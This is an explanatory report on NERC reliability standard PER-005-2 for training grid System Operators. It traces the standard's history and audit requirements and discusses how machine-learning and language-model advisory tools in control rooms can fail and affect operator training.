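# NERC Standard PER-005 and the Training of Grid Operators to Use Machine-Learning Decision Support

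## Grid operators, their training standard and machine-learning advice

A System Operator is a person in a control center who runs the high-voltage grid, or directs others in running it, in real time. Mandatory reliability standards govern much of this work in North America, and one of them, PER-005-2, sets requirements for how employers train System Operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote PER-005-2 years before language models reached control rooms, and the standard does not mention machine learning. Utilities have long used machine learning to forecast demand. Newer tools summarise alarms and, in a few cases, suggest what the operator should do next.

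### One overloaded line

Operators spend much of a shift watching screens that show flows, voltages and frequency and refresh every few seconds. They also decide whether to approve requests to take equipment out of service, talk by phone with power plants and neighbouring control centers, and read the results of contingency analysis, a program that removes lines and generators one at a time from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of primary and backup transmission control centers in the United States at about 140 and says they receive data from hundreds of thousands of substations.

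Suppose a storm knocks out one of two parallel lines. The remaining line can carry 400 megawatts indefinitely (its normal rating) but is now carrying 440. An overloaded conductor heats, stretches and sags. If it touches a tree, the line trips and its load shifts to other lines, which may then overload. Because heating takes time, owners also set emergency ratings, which are higher limits for a short period. Suppose this line's emergency rating is 440 megawatts for 30 minutes.

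The operator first has to establish that the overload is real. Power flowing into a substation must equal power flowing out, so a faulty meter usually produces readings that do not balance. The operator then chooses a remedy. Switching other equipment may reroute the flow, and cutting scheduled power transfers across the area may relieve the overload. The usual remedy is redispatch, lowering output at a power plant on one side of the bottleneck and raising it at a plant on the other. Disconnecting customers, known as load shedding, is the last resort.

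Redispatch takes time because power spreads over every available path, so only part of each megawatt moved between two plants comes off the overloaded line. If that part is a quarter, removing the excess 40 megawatts means moving 40 ÷ 0.25 = 160 megawatts of generation. At 10 megawatts a minute, the plants need 16 minutes. That leaves the operator 14 minutes to notice the problem, check it, pick the plants, test the plan in contingency analysis and make the calls. An operator who takes 20 minutes to do this can no longer solve the problem by redispatch alone.

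In the most serious cases, NERC's definitions allow operators at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within limits. These cases are violations of an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), which could cause instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages.

### Who is in charge, and who makes the rules

Three kinds of organisation would be involved in handling this overload. The Transmission Operator runs the lines in its own area and can switch them. The Balancing Authority keeps generation matched to demand, so it would be responsible for moving 160 megawatts between plants. The Reliability Coordinator watches a wider region and can order either of them to act. A single company may hold more than one of these roles. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is both Reliability Coordinator and Balancing Authority for most of its state. The California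 Independent System Operator (CAISO) is a Balancing Authority in its own area and the Reliability Coordinator for much of the western United States.

Federal law requires all three to follow NERC's standards. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, provides for a single body to write and enforce reliability standards, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC certified NERC as that body in 2006, according to NERC's comments to the Department of Energy on artificial intelligence. Industry experts draft a standard, the industry votes on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC can direct NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard itself. Once an approved standard takes effect, NERC and its regional bodies audit companies against it, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.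 Canadian provinces give the standards legal force through their own arrangements.

PER-005-2 requires each organisation to list the company-specific real-time tasks on which reliability depends, and to build its operators' training from that list. The organisation must also verify that each operator can perform their assigned tasks.

### Which tools are in use, and which are not yet

Here, an advisory tool is machine-learning software that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person decides. NERC distinguishes three modes of using artificial intelligence in grid operation. In active control, the software changes settings on the grid. In co-pilot mode, it proposes steps for the operator to accept or refuse. In decision support, it supplies a forecast or a summary and the operator works out what to do. Advisory tools belong to the co-pilot and decision-support modes. These two modes are not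 sharply separated, and a software update can change which one a product belongs to.

Forecasting is the most established use. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the company had deployed two machine-learning tools by August 2025, one predicting how much energy the state's batteries hold and the other how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. The tools run on an internal platform that staff use to analyse problems in the market, which is quite different from advising an operator in an emergency. A language model that reads grid measurements and recommends emergency actions appears in the same document only as a possibility.

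CAISO has gone further with Genie, a set of language-model agents from the vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI). Genie reviews outage requests, which owners file before taking equipment out of service. It was still a pilot in July 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes staff testing each of four agents separately because, an OATI vice president said, such systems can hallucinate. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was in production a year later, but this is the vendor's account, since its author, Khuhro, is a senior vice president at OATI. CAISO's reliability area receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. Another agent monitors critical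 outages through the day and raises alerts. Human reviewers make all final decisions. Khuhro gives figures for Genie's speed but not for how often its analysis is wrong. Latitude Media reported that the pilot's first measure of success was also time saved.

The best-documented language-model tool in production at a North American grid operator runs mostly the night before. Tools meant for the 14 minutes are mostly at an earlier stage.

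The alarm assistant aLLarMa comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities fund. When a line trips, dozens of related alarms may reach the operator at once, and aLLarMa lets the operator ask about them in plain English. It stores the grid as a graph that links each piece of equipment to its neighbours and its alarms, and it returns a table, a diagram and a written explanation from a language model. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an application for real-time data, alarms and network analysis. The public can try a demonstration site, and slides that EPRI (2026) showed in March describe the online version as early-stage and covering a single substation. The slides also list basic suggested actions as a new feature for 2026. These will be harder to check than alarm summaries, because the operator can't just compare them with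 the alarm list and must work out independently what to do.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is building something closer to a full co-pilot. NREL described its eGridGPT as a research effort in which the software analyses procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid, before the operator decides. Choi (2026) reports in *Control Room of the Future* that SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the same project, runs on a model installed on the utility's own premises. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have designed agents to follow the steps a human operator would take on our overloaded line. In the design Khuhro describes, the agents look for overloads and voltage violations, identify the transfer paths, check generator settings and reactive limits (how much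 the equipment can support voltage), then rerun contingency analysis on any action they propose.

The American Public Power Association reports that the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, plans to use artificial intelligence to detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is also funding tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

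It is hard to tell how many control rooms already have features of this kind. A survey by CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, covered 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, but it dates from late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* listed alarm management and congestion management among five use cases with enough maturity and interest to study closely. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* grades commercial control-room software from "traditional", with no sign of machine learning, to "native", with machine learning in the core of the system. The grades rest on vendors' public claims, which the laboratory did not test. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that uneven results, and results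 that nobody can audit, were still holding back wider use in October 2026.

### Four ways the advice goes wrong

Advisory tools can fail when the grid moves outside the conditions in their training data. Choi lists extreme and edge cases among the hurdles to using artificial intelligence in grid operation, along with a shortage of training data, much of which is covered by confidentiality agreements. One of the seven models that ERCOT averages is a random forest, which predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data and so cannot forecast a value above the highest one in that data. Suppose large flexible loads have never drawn more than 3,000 megawatts, and new sites then push the total to 3,600. The forest will still forecast 3,000 or less, unless its developers have trained it on changes in load instead of levels. Other models may do better, but the forest still lowers the average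 in the hours when the operator most needs the forecast.

Even a sound model can give bad advice if its telemetry, the stream of measurements from the field, is wrong. Meters freeze, drop out and report the wrong sign. If the meter on the overloaded line stuck at 380 megawatts just before the storm, a tool that reads it will show 20 megawatts to spare on a line that is 40 megawatts over its limit. ERCOT found that most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data to the conventional software that dispatches generators, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The Pacific Northwest researchers consider stale data a danger to language-model agents in particular, and Khuhro cites their warning that it leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

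Many forecasting tools give a range with a probability attached, such as a 90% chance that demand in two hours will fall within 1,000 megawatts of the forecast. That figure is calibrated if, over many such forecasts, demand falls within the range about nine times in ten. Developers check calibration on past data, but the grid then changes. After a year of new batteries and rooftop solar, the central forecast may still look accurate even though demand falls within the range only seven times in ten. The tool still displays 90%, so an operator who holds backup generation to cover one miss in ten now faces three, and no single forecast reveals the problem. A good record in one place also does not carry over to another, and the practitioners on Khuhro's panel advised validating a tool separately for each Balancing Authority.

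Language models can also produce fluent text that is wrong. An assistant asked how to relieve the overloaded line might give a switching instruction that names the wrong breaker, or quote a step from a procedure the company withdrew last year. The bad instruction would read like a good one. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest team found that language models make up categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by returning a query in the wrong database language.

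EPRI claims that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that guardrails in the design "eliminate hallucinations". Keeping the data separate is a real protection, because the language model cannot make up the figures in the table if they come straight from a database. It can still misread the question and fetch the wrong table, or explain the right table badly, and nobody can check a suggested action by looking it up as they could a figure. EPRI researchers also tested language models on questions from 35 areas of the power industry, and EPRI Journal reports materially lower reliability on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. An operator's questions during an emergency are open-ended, and the article recommends human oversight for any work critical to reliability.

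Better models will shrink this problem, though perhaps more slowly in control rooms than elsewhere, because security standards have kept much of this software off the cloud. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) says the rules currently permit no cloud service, and the laboratory wants its model to run on a laptop. Others read the rules less strictly, and the Pacific Northwest team points to cloud-based control-room applications that comply. But a utility that keeps everything on its own premises will normally run a model with openly published weights rather than the strongest one on the market.

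In all four cases the operator is the last safeguard. Vendors and laboratories promise to keep a human in the loop, but that helps only if the human can tell good advice from bad. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and an operator with 14 minutes to act has a strong reason to accept the suggestion on the screen. Does a standard that never mentions these tools therefore require employers to teach operators how they fail? And could an operator who has relied on such a tool for a few years still find the 160 megawatts without it?

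## How the training requirements changed from PER-002 to PER-005-2

Under PER-005-2, each employer uses its own list of tasks to work out how many hours of training an operator needs. Earlier standards set a minimum amount of emergency training. The best-known minimum, 32 hours a year under PER-005-1, has not applied in the United States since mid-2016.

| Standard | Minimum emergency training per operator | When the minimum applied in the United States |
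|---|---|---|
| PER-002-0 | Five days a year | Until 31 March 2011 |
| PER-005-1 | 32 hours every 12 months | 1 April 2011 to 30 June 2016 |
| PER-005-2 | No fixed amount | From 1 July 2016 |

These dates follow from FERC's approval orders, under which each requirement takes effect on the first day of a calendar quarter. As the fixed minimum was reduced and then removed, the standard expanded to cover more people, mostly because FERC insisted.

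### Five days a year

In August 2003, when NERC's standards were still voluntary, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force identified inadequate operator training as a factor common to this blackout and earlier ones. According to FERC (2010), the task force found that some operators had too little training in recognising emergencies, which contributed to their failure to declare one while they could still have intervened. The task force also urged NERC to require training on "abnormal automation system activity" for grid operators, their supervisors and IT support staff, but neither PER-005-1 nor PER-005-2 mentions automation.

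FERC approved the first mandatory standards in March 2007, in Order 693. One of them, PER-002-0, required Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities to set objectives for their training programs, plan initial and continuing training, keep records, and use instructors who knew grid operation and could teach it. They also had to give each operator at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. Another standard, PER-004-1, set the same five-day minimum for Reliability Coordinators.

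PER-002-0 set the amount of emergency training but left most of the content to employers, so a company could satisfy the five-day rule with five days of the wrong training. FERC approved the standard but, in the same order, told NERC to identify what training should achieve for each job and to require a systematic approach to training. Under that approach, an employer analyses the job to find the skills and knowledge it takes, designs and delivers training to match, checks that people can do the work, and revises the training if they can't. FERC also wanted simulators at companies that control a significant share of load and generation, which suggests that the "realistic simulations" in PER-002-0 did not have to involve a simulator.

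Order 693 also directed NERC to train more people:

- Reliability Coordinators, under formal requirements like those in PER-002-0
- operators at local transmission control centers, who carry out instructions from a regional grid operator
- dispatchers at the central offices of generating companies
- support staff who plan outages or calculate operating limits

FERC was concerned about people who only take instructions, and it gave the example of a dispatcher. A Balancing Authority may direct a generating company to deliver 300 megawatts, and the company's dispatch center then decides which of its plants will supply them. In an emergency, the instruction may be very short and require immediate action. Even if a System Operator makes the right decision about an overloaded line, they still depend on the dispatcher to understand the instruction.

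### A task list and 32 hours

NERC had started work on a replacement before Order 693. In autumn 2006, 174 people at 91 organisations commented on a first draft (NERC, 2007). The board adopted the final text, PER-005-1, in February 2009.

NERC's PER-005-1, *System Personnel Training*, required every Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator to list the reliability-related tasks its operators perform. Each company had to update the list every calendar year, write learning objectives and training materials based on it, deliver the training and evaluate the program annually. It also had to verify at least once that each operator could perform each assigned task. If the list changed, the company had six months to verify operators on the new or modified tasks. For example, a Transmission Operator would likely list relieving an overloaded line. It would then have to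 work out what an operator needs to know to do this, teach it, and keep evidence that the operator could do it.

PER-005-1 also required at least 32 hours of emergency operations training every 12 months, including training in system restoration, the work of bringing a grid back after a blackout. That is four eight-hour days, one fewer than before. PER-002-0 had called for all companies to use realistic simulations, but PER-005-1 required simulation technology only for companies that controlled facilities with an IROL, or had protection systems or operating guides for dealing with IROL violations. Those companies now needed technology that reproduces how the grid behaves, such as a simulator, while others could use drills, exercises or other training.

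Under PER-005-1, the employer's analysis therefore determined the content of the training program, but NERC set the minimum amount of emergency training. NERC had given "an adequate amount of training" as one of the reasons for having the standard.

### What FERC approved in 2010, and what it found missing

FERC approved PER-005-1 on 18 November 2010 in Order 742 (Federal Register, 2010). None of the 28 parties that commented opposed approval, and FERC ordered no changes to the requirements. But it asked whether it could still enforce the requirements for continuing training and competent instructors, which PER-002-0 had stated expressly and PER-005-1 did not mention.

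Most commenters answered that any systematic approach to training inherently includes both continuing training and competent instructors. NERC agreed about continuing training. It called the old requirement for instructors important and offered to reassess whether a later version should state it more explicitly. Two utilities, MidAmerican and NV Energy, wanted explicit language on continuing training because they doubted that anyone could enforce it otherwise. Kansas City Power & Light thought continuing training was unnecessary for routine tasks. FERC found that any systematic approach would entail continual training, both to refresh operators' knowledge and to cover new tasks. It concluded the same about competent instructors but told NERC to carry out the reassessment.

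This ruling affects more than instructors, because it means that the words "systematic approach" can impose enforceable duties that are not in the text of the standard. Companies may disagree about what those duties are. FERC had drawn on a Department of Energy handbook for nuclear facilities to describe what a systematic approach would assess, and Wisconsin Electric objected that this created a second compliance checklist outside the standard. FERC replied that the handbook was a particularly good model but not mandatory. It also confirmed that training must address the gap between the skills a task requires and those each operator has.

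FERC was less satisfied with which operators the standard covered. In the Northeast and mid-Atlantic, regional bodies such as PJM Interconnection are the Transmission Operators, but utilities such as PECO Energy run local control centers that carry out their instructions. The local operators can also act on their own, for example to protect equipment or to restore power after a blackout. NERC argued that it did not need to name them, because the Transmission Operator has ultimate responsibility for the work. FERC rejected this argument because PER-005-1 required a company to train only its own System Operators, so PJM did not have to train PECO's operators. FERC called the omission "a reliability gap". Three regions with this arrangement had a combined peak load of more than 200 gigawatts.

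FERC directed NERC to write training requirements for local control center operators. The directives from Order 693 on generator dispatchers and support staff were still outstanding, as was a directive to consider the staff who maintain the energy management system (EMS). The EMS is the main control-room software, and its functions include contingency analysis and alarm processing. NERC also had to consider a grace period for any company that later acquired an IROL and therefore needed a simulator.

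In Order 693, FERC asked whether NERC could measure how effective the training was, and it later asked whether NERC could measure the effect of the standard itself. Most commenters thought such measures were unfeasible or unnecessary. Platte River Power Authority pointed out that grids and operating situations differ too much for comparison. NERC said that each company's annual evaluation already provided a meaningful assessment, and that operators' performance in real emergencies, which are rare, would not be a useful regular measure. FERC accepted that a measure specific to PER-005-1 might be impracticable and encouraged NERC to continue with a general project on performance measures. When NERC reopened the standard three years later, it had no agreed way to tell whether 32 hours was the right amount of training.

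PER-005-1 took effect in stages. Under FERC's formula, the 32-hour rule started on 1 April 2011, the task list and verification on 1 April 2013, and the simulation rule on 1 April 2014. For two years, the 32-hour rule was the only part of PER-005-1 in force, alongside what remained of the older standards. That may help explain why people still associate the standard with 32 hours.

### More people, no fixed hours

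In February 2013 NERC convened an informal group of industry experts, its own staff and staff from FERC's reliability office to deal with the outstanding directives. The group drafted PER-005-2, and a formal drafting team then revised it through several rounds of comment. The standard received about 75% approval in a January 2014 ballot. NERC's board adopted it on 6 February 2014, and FERC approved it on 19 June.

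The additions follow FERC's list closely. The first new group is local control center operators, who are covered through their employers, the Transmission Owners. PER-005-2 applies to those who can act independently to operate the owner's high-voltage transmission facilities, or to direct their operation, in real time, but it excludes field switching crews. These operators need a full program much like the one for System Operators, with a task list and verification. The second group is generator dispatchers who work at a central office and develop instructions for individual plants. The standard excludes plant operators and dispatchers who only pass instructions on. The third group is Operations Support Personnel, staff who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day, or who determine operating limits, in direct support of real-time operations.

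Dispatchers and support staff have a lighter requirement. Employers must train dispatchers on how their jobs affect reliable operation, and support staff on how their jobs affect the real-time tasks of System Operators, but need not verify that either group can perform each task. The drafting team based this difference on Order 693, in which FERC said that these groups' training need not be as extensive as that of System Operators.

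NERC left EMS staff out of the training requirements in PER-005-2. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014) bases this decision on a review of grid incidents between October 2010 and May 2013. Analysts had assigned causes to 208 of them. A search for human error or lack of training produced 44 incidents, but closer study found that these factors had contributed to only 10. Six of the 10 involved a loss of the EMS or of the system that collects field data and sends commands to equipment, and the reviewers attributed two of those six to a lack of training. They concluded that EMS staff should receive training but that the evidence did not support requiring it under this standard.

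Two out of 208 is a small share, but the data covered less than three years and the control-room software of the time. FERC accepted the exclusion and told NERC to reassess it if later incidents no longer supported it. The same staff would probably maintain an alarm assistant or a forecasting tool today, so a utility that installs one may have no duty under PER-005-2 to train them. That depends on their other work, since someone who also assesses next-day outages would count as Operations Support Personnel.

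The other major change was the removal of the 32-hour rule. FERC had not directed this change; the informal group proposed it. NERC's *Project 2010-01 Training* describes the old rule as redundant and "unnecessarily prescriptive". In the published standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the drafting team explains that "the appropriate number of hours would be identified as part of the systematic approach", during the analysis phase, and that any further hours might merely repeat what operators had already covered.

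NERC told FERC that a uniform minimum for emergency training was unnecessary and inconsistent with the systematic approach. It reasoned that many of an operator's tasks involve emergencies, so a company must include emergency tasks on its list and analyse the skills they take. The company's training requirements must then include the frequency and amount of emergency training that operators need to perform those tasks competently. NERC also argued that a uniform minimum would not account for the differences between companies and the risks they pose to the grid.

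Some commenters wanted to keep the 32 hours, but NERC's *Consideration of Comments Summary* (2013) does not name them or give their reasons. The drafting team answered that each company should decide through its training program how often to hold emergency training, according to its needs.

NERC's claim that a 32-hour minimum is inconsistent with a systematic approach to training is hard to accept. PER-005-1 contained both, and FERC had approved them together. A minimum does not stop a company from analysing its needs, and if the analysis showed that operators needed 50 hours, the company had to provide 50 under either version. Removing the minimum made a difference only where a company's own analysis called for fewer than 32 hours. If a company with 40 operators concluded that 20 hours was enough, PER-005-1 would have required another 12 hours each, or 480 hours a year in total.

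Whether those 480 hours were wasteful depends on how good the analysis is. A small company with few emergency duties might well have spent them on repetition, as the drafting team feared. But the company that does the analysis also pays for the training and has to cover the shifts of the people in class, so it has a reason to settle on a low number of hours. The old rule protected against that, and an auditor could check compliance by adding up the hours in the training records. NERC had used incident data to decide about the EMS staff, but it justified removing the hours requirement only by the logic of the systematic approach.

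FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) repeats NERC's reason for removing the 32 hours, then approves the standard without discussing the removal in its findings. As far as the order records, no one pursued the issue at that stage. FERC received two sets of comments. Seven grid operators, including CAISO and ERCOT, jointly supported approval. PJM criticised the standard as too prescriptive and preferred a system in which an outside body accredits each company's training program. FERC replied that a company could use accreditation as long as its program still met every requirement of PER-005-2.

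Companies must still repeat emergency training. NERC assured FERC that removing the 32-hour requirement would not end the obligation to provide continual emergency training, and quoted the finding in Order 742 that any systematic approach includes it. But that obligation now depends on FERC's interpretation of the phrase "systematic approach" in the standard, and on whatever schedule each company sets for itself.

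### The 32-hour rule in course advertising

PER-005-2 took effect in the United States on 1 July 2016, the first day of the first quarter at least 24 months after FERC's approval. Canadian dates differ. In British Columbia, for example, most of the requirements took effect on 1 October 2016. A standard of this kind stays mandatory until FERC approves its replacement or retirement, so an employer should check NERC's current list of standards before relying on a summary of the rules.

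Course advertising is less reliable than that list. The sales page for 360training's *Bulk Electric System Restoration II*, a two-hour course, has a 2026 copyright notice but still presents the 32 hours as a current requirement of "NERC Standard PER-005", with no version number, in wording almost identical to PER-005-1. The page also lists zero hours of credit under "EO", which presumably stands for emergency operations. If so, the course might not have counted toward the 32 hours even when the rule was in force.

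An employer who believes the advertisement will not break any rule by providing 32 hours, and some may have good reasons to keep that number. Operators separately need continuing-education hours to keep their NERC credential. Treating 32 hours as enough would be a more serious mistake, because a company whose own analysis calls for 45 hours of emergency training must provide all 45. It might need the extra hours because its operators now have to handle a storm both with and without an advisory tool.

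## What PER-005-2 requires and how auditors check it

The six requirements of PER-005-2, R1 to R6, and their lists of evidence fill about five of its 16 pages. Most of the other pages hold penalty tables, advice and explanations, which companies do not have to follow. Those pages still matter because R1 requires companies to use "a systematic approach" to training without defining the phrase.

### The six requirements

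R1 covers System Operators. Every Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator must use a systematic approach to develop and run a training program for them. The company must:

1. list its own real-time tasks that matter for reliability, using a method it has defined and written down, and review the list each calendar year
2. design and develop training materials based on the list
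3. deliver the training
4. evaluate the program each calendar year and make any changes that the evaluation identifies

R1 does not supply an initial list of tasks or recommend a method for making one. One company might list every task that can change a flow or a voltage. Another might survey its operators and keep only the tasks they rate as important. R1 permits both methods, even if only one produces a list that includes checking a demand forecast before deciding how much backup generation to hold. The choice matters because R1 does not require training materials for a task that is missing from the list, and nobody has to verify that operators can do it.

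A company can meet the yearly deadlines with almost 24 months between reviews. NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, a January 2014 form for auditors, defines a calendar year as 1 January to 31 December. A company that reviews its list on 2 January 2026 and again on 30 December 2027 has therefore met the deadline in both years.

The duty to make changes is also weak because it covers only changes that the evaluation identifies. If a company records in its evaluation that operators misread the new alarm assistant and need more training on it, it must provide that training. If the evaluation doesn't cover the assistant, the company has no duty to change that training, although an auditor might question how systematic the evaluation was.

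Under R2, Transmission Owners have the same four duties for their local control center operators. Each owner needs its own task list. A PECO operator who carries out PJM's instructions does different work from the PJM operator who gives them.

R3 keeps the PER-005-1 requirement to verify that each operator can perform each assigned task. R4 keeps the rule that companies with IROL responsibilities must use a simulator or similar technology in emergency training. Both now also cover local control center operators.

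R5 requires employers to teach Operations Support Personnel, such as outage planners, how their work affects the tasks on the R1 list, and to evaluate this training every calendar year. Suppose on the day of the storm a planner had approved maintenance on a third line, leaving the operator fewer ways to reroute power. Under R5, the planner should learn how such an approval makes an overload harder to relieve. The planner does not have to learn how to relieve it, and NERC's instructions in the draft worksheet told auditors not to look for that ability.

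CAISO's outage reviewers probably belong to this group because they assess next-day outages. If so, the people who work with Genie get only this lighter training, with no task list or verification of their own.

R6 requires generating companies to teach their central-office dispatchers how their jobs affect the grid in normal operation and in emergencies. For example, a dispatcher directed to raise output by 160 megawatts might choose the cheapest plant, but if that plant is on the wrong side of the bottleneck, the extra power would add to the overload. R6 does not refer to a task list, so the generating company decides what its dispatchers need to know about such cases. The company must evaluate their training every calendar year.

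### Which parts are binding

According to NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), only the applicability, requirements and effective dates of a reliability standard are mandatory and enforceable. The other components inform companies and show how auditors will assess them.

| Part of PER-005-2 | What it contains | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability, requirements, effective dates | Who must do what, and from when | Yes |
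| Measures | Types of evidence that may show compliance | No |
| Violation risk factors and severity levels | How serious each kind of violation is | No, but they affect the size of a penalty |
| Guidelines and rationale | Advice on method and the drafting team's reasons | No |

The measures in PER-005-2 can be mistaken for requirements because they also use the word "shall". Under one measure, companies shall have training records available that show names, course titles and dates. A company without these records could offer other proof that it delivered the training, but it might struggle to find any that would convince an auditor.

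The distinction also affects training hours. The drafting team's statement that a company's analysis would identify the right number of hours is in the rationale, so a company does not violate a requirement merely by never working out a number. To object, an auditor would have to argue that the program did not meet R1's requirement to be systematic, and could cite what NERC told FERC when it removed the 32-hour minimum.

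Even then, the violation would not be at the highest severity level. Under NERC's severity levels for R1, having no task list is "severe", and so is failing to deliver training based on the list. Failing to use a systematic approach is one level lower, and skipping the yearly review or evaluation is one level below that.

NERC may soon change the manual. Proposed revisions went to a ballot in October 2026, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees compliance in most of Texas. For now, the guidelines and outside handbooks are still advisory, but they give the fullest available account of what R1's undefined phrase means.

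### The systematic approach, applied to one task

NERC's guidelines summarize the systematic approach in one sentence and refer readers to handbooks written for nuclear facilities for more detail. The main one, the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) *Training Program Handbook* (1994), divides the work into analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation, a sequence trainers call ADDIE. DOE reaffirmed the handbook in June 2014, the month FERC approved PER-005-2. The reaffirmed edition adds that it "contains no requirements" and changes "must" to "should" in many places. DOE cancelled another handbook on NERC's list, *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1997), in February 2016, five months before PER-005-2 took effect.

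A Transmission Operator that followed the main handbook would first collect its procedures, equipment manuals and incident reports and consult experienced operators. Together they would divide the job into broad areas, such as managing flows on the transmission system, and write a short statement of each task, for example "return an overloaded line to within its limit".

Operators then rate each task for importance, difficulty and frequency, and the company uses the average ratings to sort the tasks into groups. The handbook gives these groups confusing names. "Train" means formal instruction, "Overtrain" means formal instruction followed by periodic practice, and "No Train" means that people can learn the task on the job. Relieving a serious overload is important, difficult and fairly rare, so a company would probably choose "Overtrain". Frequency normally counts for less than the other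 two ratings, which helps keep rare emergencies in the program.

According to the handbook, the classical method can be slow and laborious, especially when people expect too much detail. A utility with a dozen operators would gain little from averaging questionnaires. The handbook suggests that three or four experts meeting with job-qualified staff and supervisors can provide reasonable assurance that a first task list is accurate.

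The next step is to analyse the task itself. For the overloaded line, the company would record:

- the starting conditions: one of two parallel lines is out, and the other is carrying 440 megawatts against a normal rating of 400
- the critical steps: confirm the overload from other meters, calculate how much generation to move, choose the plants, test the plan in contingency analysis and make the calls
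- the knowledge and skills behind those steps, such as knowing that only a quarter of each megawatt moved will come off the line

If the control room has an alarm assistant, the company can take account of it here by deciding whether the operator starts with the assistant running and whether checking its suggestion against the meters is a critical step. The handbook does not discuss advisory tools, but it includes equipment manuals among the documents to review. It also gives equipment changes that don't routinely reach the training program as an example of a problem that training may solve.

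### Writing the performance standard

A performance standard describes an acceptable result. In its guidelines, NERC asks for a standard that people can measure or observe, and suggests considering how quickly, accurately or well someone must do the task. In NERC's example, when an operating limit is violated, the operator must use the correct procedure to bring the loading back within normal limits.

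An assessor can easily check the loading in that example, but the example has no deadline. Redispatch on our line takes 16 minutes once the plants start changing their output. An operator who takes 20 minutes to decide what to do will bring the line back to 400 megawatts after 36 minutes. Unless the company's procedure sets a time limit, that operator meets NERC's sample standard, even though the line stays above its normal rating six minutes longer than its emergency rating allows.

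A better standard for this task would be:

> When one of two parallel lines is lost and the other is carrying 440 megawatts, the operator confirms the overload from at least two independent readings and reduces the flow to 400 megawatts or less within 30 minutes, without overloading other equipment or disconnecting customers.

The conditions in the first half matter as much as the result. A company could test the same task differently by adding "with the alarm assistant switched off" or "while the assistant shows a flow of 380 megawatts", but PER-005-2 does not require either condition.

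Under the handbook, the designer turns the standard into a learning objective for the whole task, then adds smaller objectives for the knowledge and skills the task requires, such as calculating the redispatch needed to relieve an overload. The designer then writes at least one test item for each objective, with an answer key, and has at least three experts check it. One item might describe an overload on a different line and require the operator to calculate how much generation to move.

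A written question can test the arithmetic, but the whole task needs a more realistic setting. The handbook recommends considering a simulator for tasks that involve teamwork or diagnosis under stress, or that trainees would not normally meet on the job. Relieving a serious overload fits all of these descriptions. If a company cannot test an entire task, the handbook suggests testing the steps that contain important decisions, which here would include confirming the overload and choosing the plants.

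In the development phase, the company writes the lesson plan and builds the exercise. The instructor needs a scenario in which a storm trips the first line, someone to play the power plants on the phone, and a checklist for scoring. The handbook includes a tryout at this stage. It might show that the simulated plants respond faster than real ones, giving trainees time they wouldn't have in the control room.

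Implementation means holding the classes and exercises, assessing trainees during them and keeping records. Evaluation then uses feedback from former trainees and their supervisors. Suppose supervisors report a few months later that operators still take 18 minutes to decide how to relieve an overload. Under the handbook's approach, the company would list the possible causes and rule them out one at a time before adding another class, because faulty equipment or a poor procedure can also slow decisions. If contingency analysis takes six minutes to run, more training will not help much.

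The same question will come up when an operator accepts bad advice from a tool. The company might need to repair the tool, change the procedure for using it, or teach operators to check its output, and the incident alone may not show which of these is needed.

### What auditors ask for

NERC and its regional bodies can check compliance through audits, spot checks, investigations and companies' own reports. PER-005-2 requires companies to keep evidence from the past three years or since their last audit, whichever period is longer. Under British Columbia's copy of the standard, the provincial utilities commission is responsible for enforcement.

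NERC's draft worksheet is the most detailed description of an audit. NERC revised it in response to industry comments on 27 January 2014, ten days before its board adopted PER-005-2, so later versions may differ. A company preparing for an audit should get the current form for its jurisdiction. Alberta, for example, has AESO's *Alberta Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, for a version of the standard that took effect there in December 2019.

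For R1, the draft asks a company to explain in its own words how it complies and to supply evidence such as:

- its task list and the written method behind it
- a memo, meeting minutes or a dated list to show that it reviewed the tasks each calendar year
- samples of training materials that the auditor selects
- a chart of its System Operators and the tasks they perform
- a list of the training it delivered, with attendance logs for a sample of sessions
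- proof of the yearly evaluation and a list of the changes it called for

The auditor checks that the company followed its own method to draw up the task list and that the sampled materials support the listed tasks. The auditor also picks individual operators from the chart and looks for their names in the attendance logs. The auditor then compares the changes in the yearly evaluation with the training materials or other documents, to gain reasonable assurance that the company made them.

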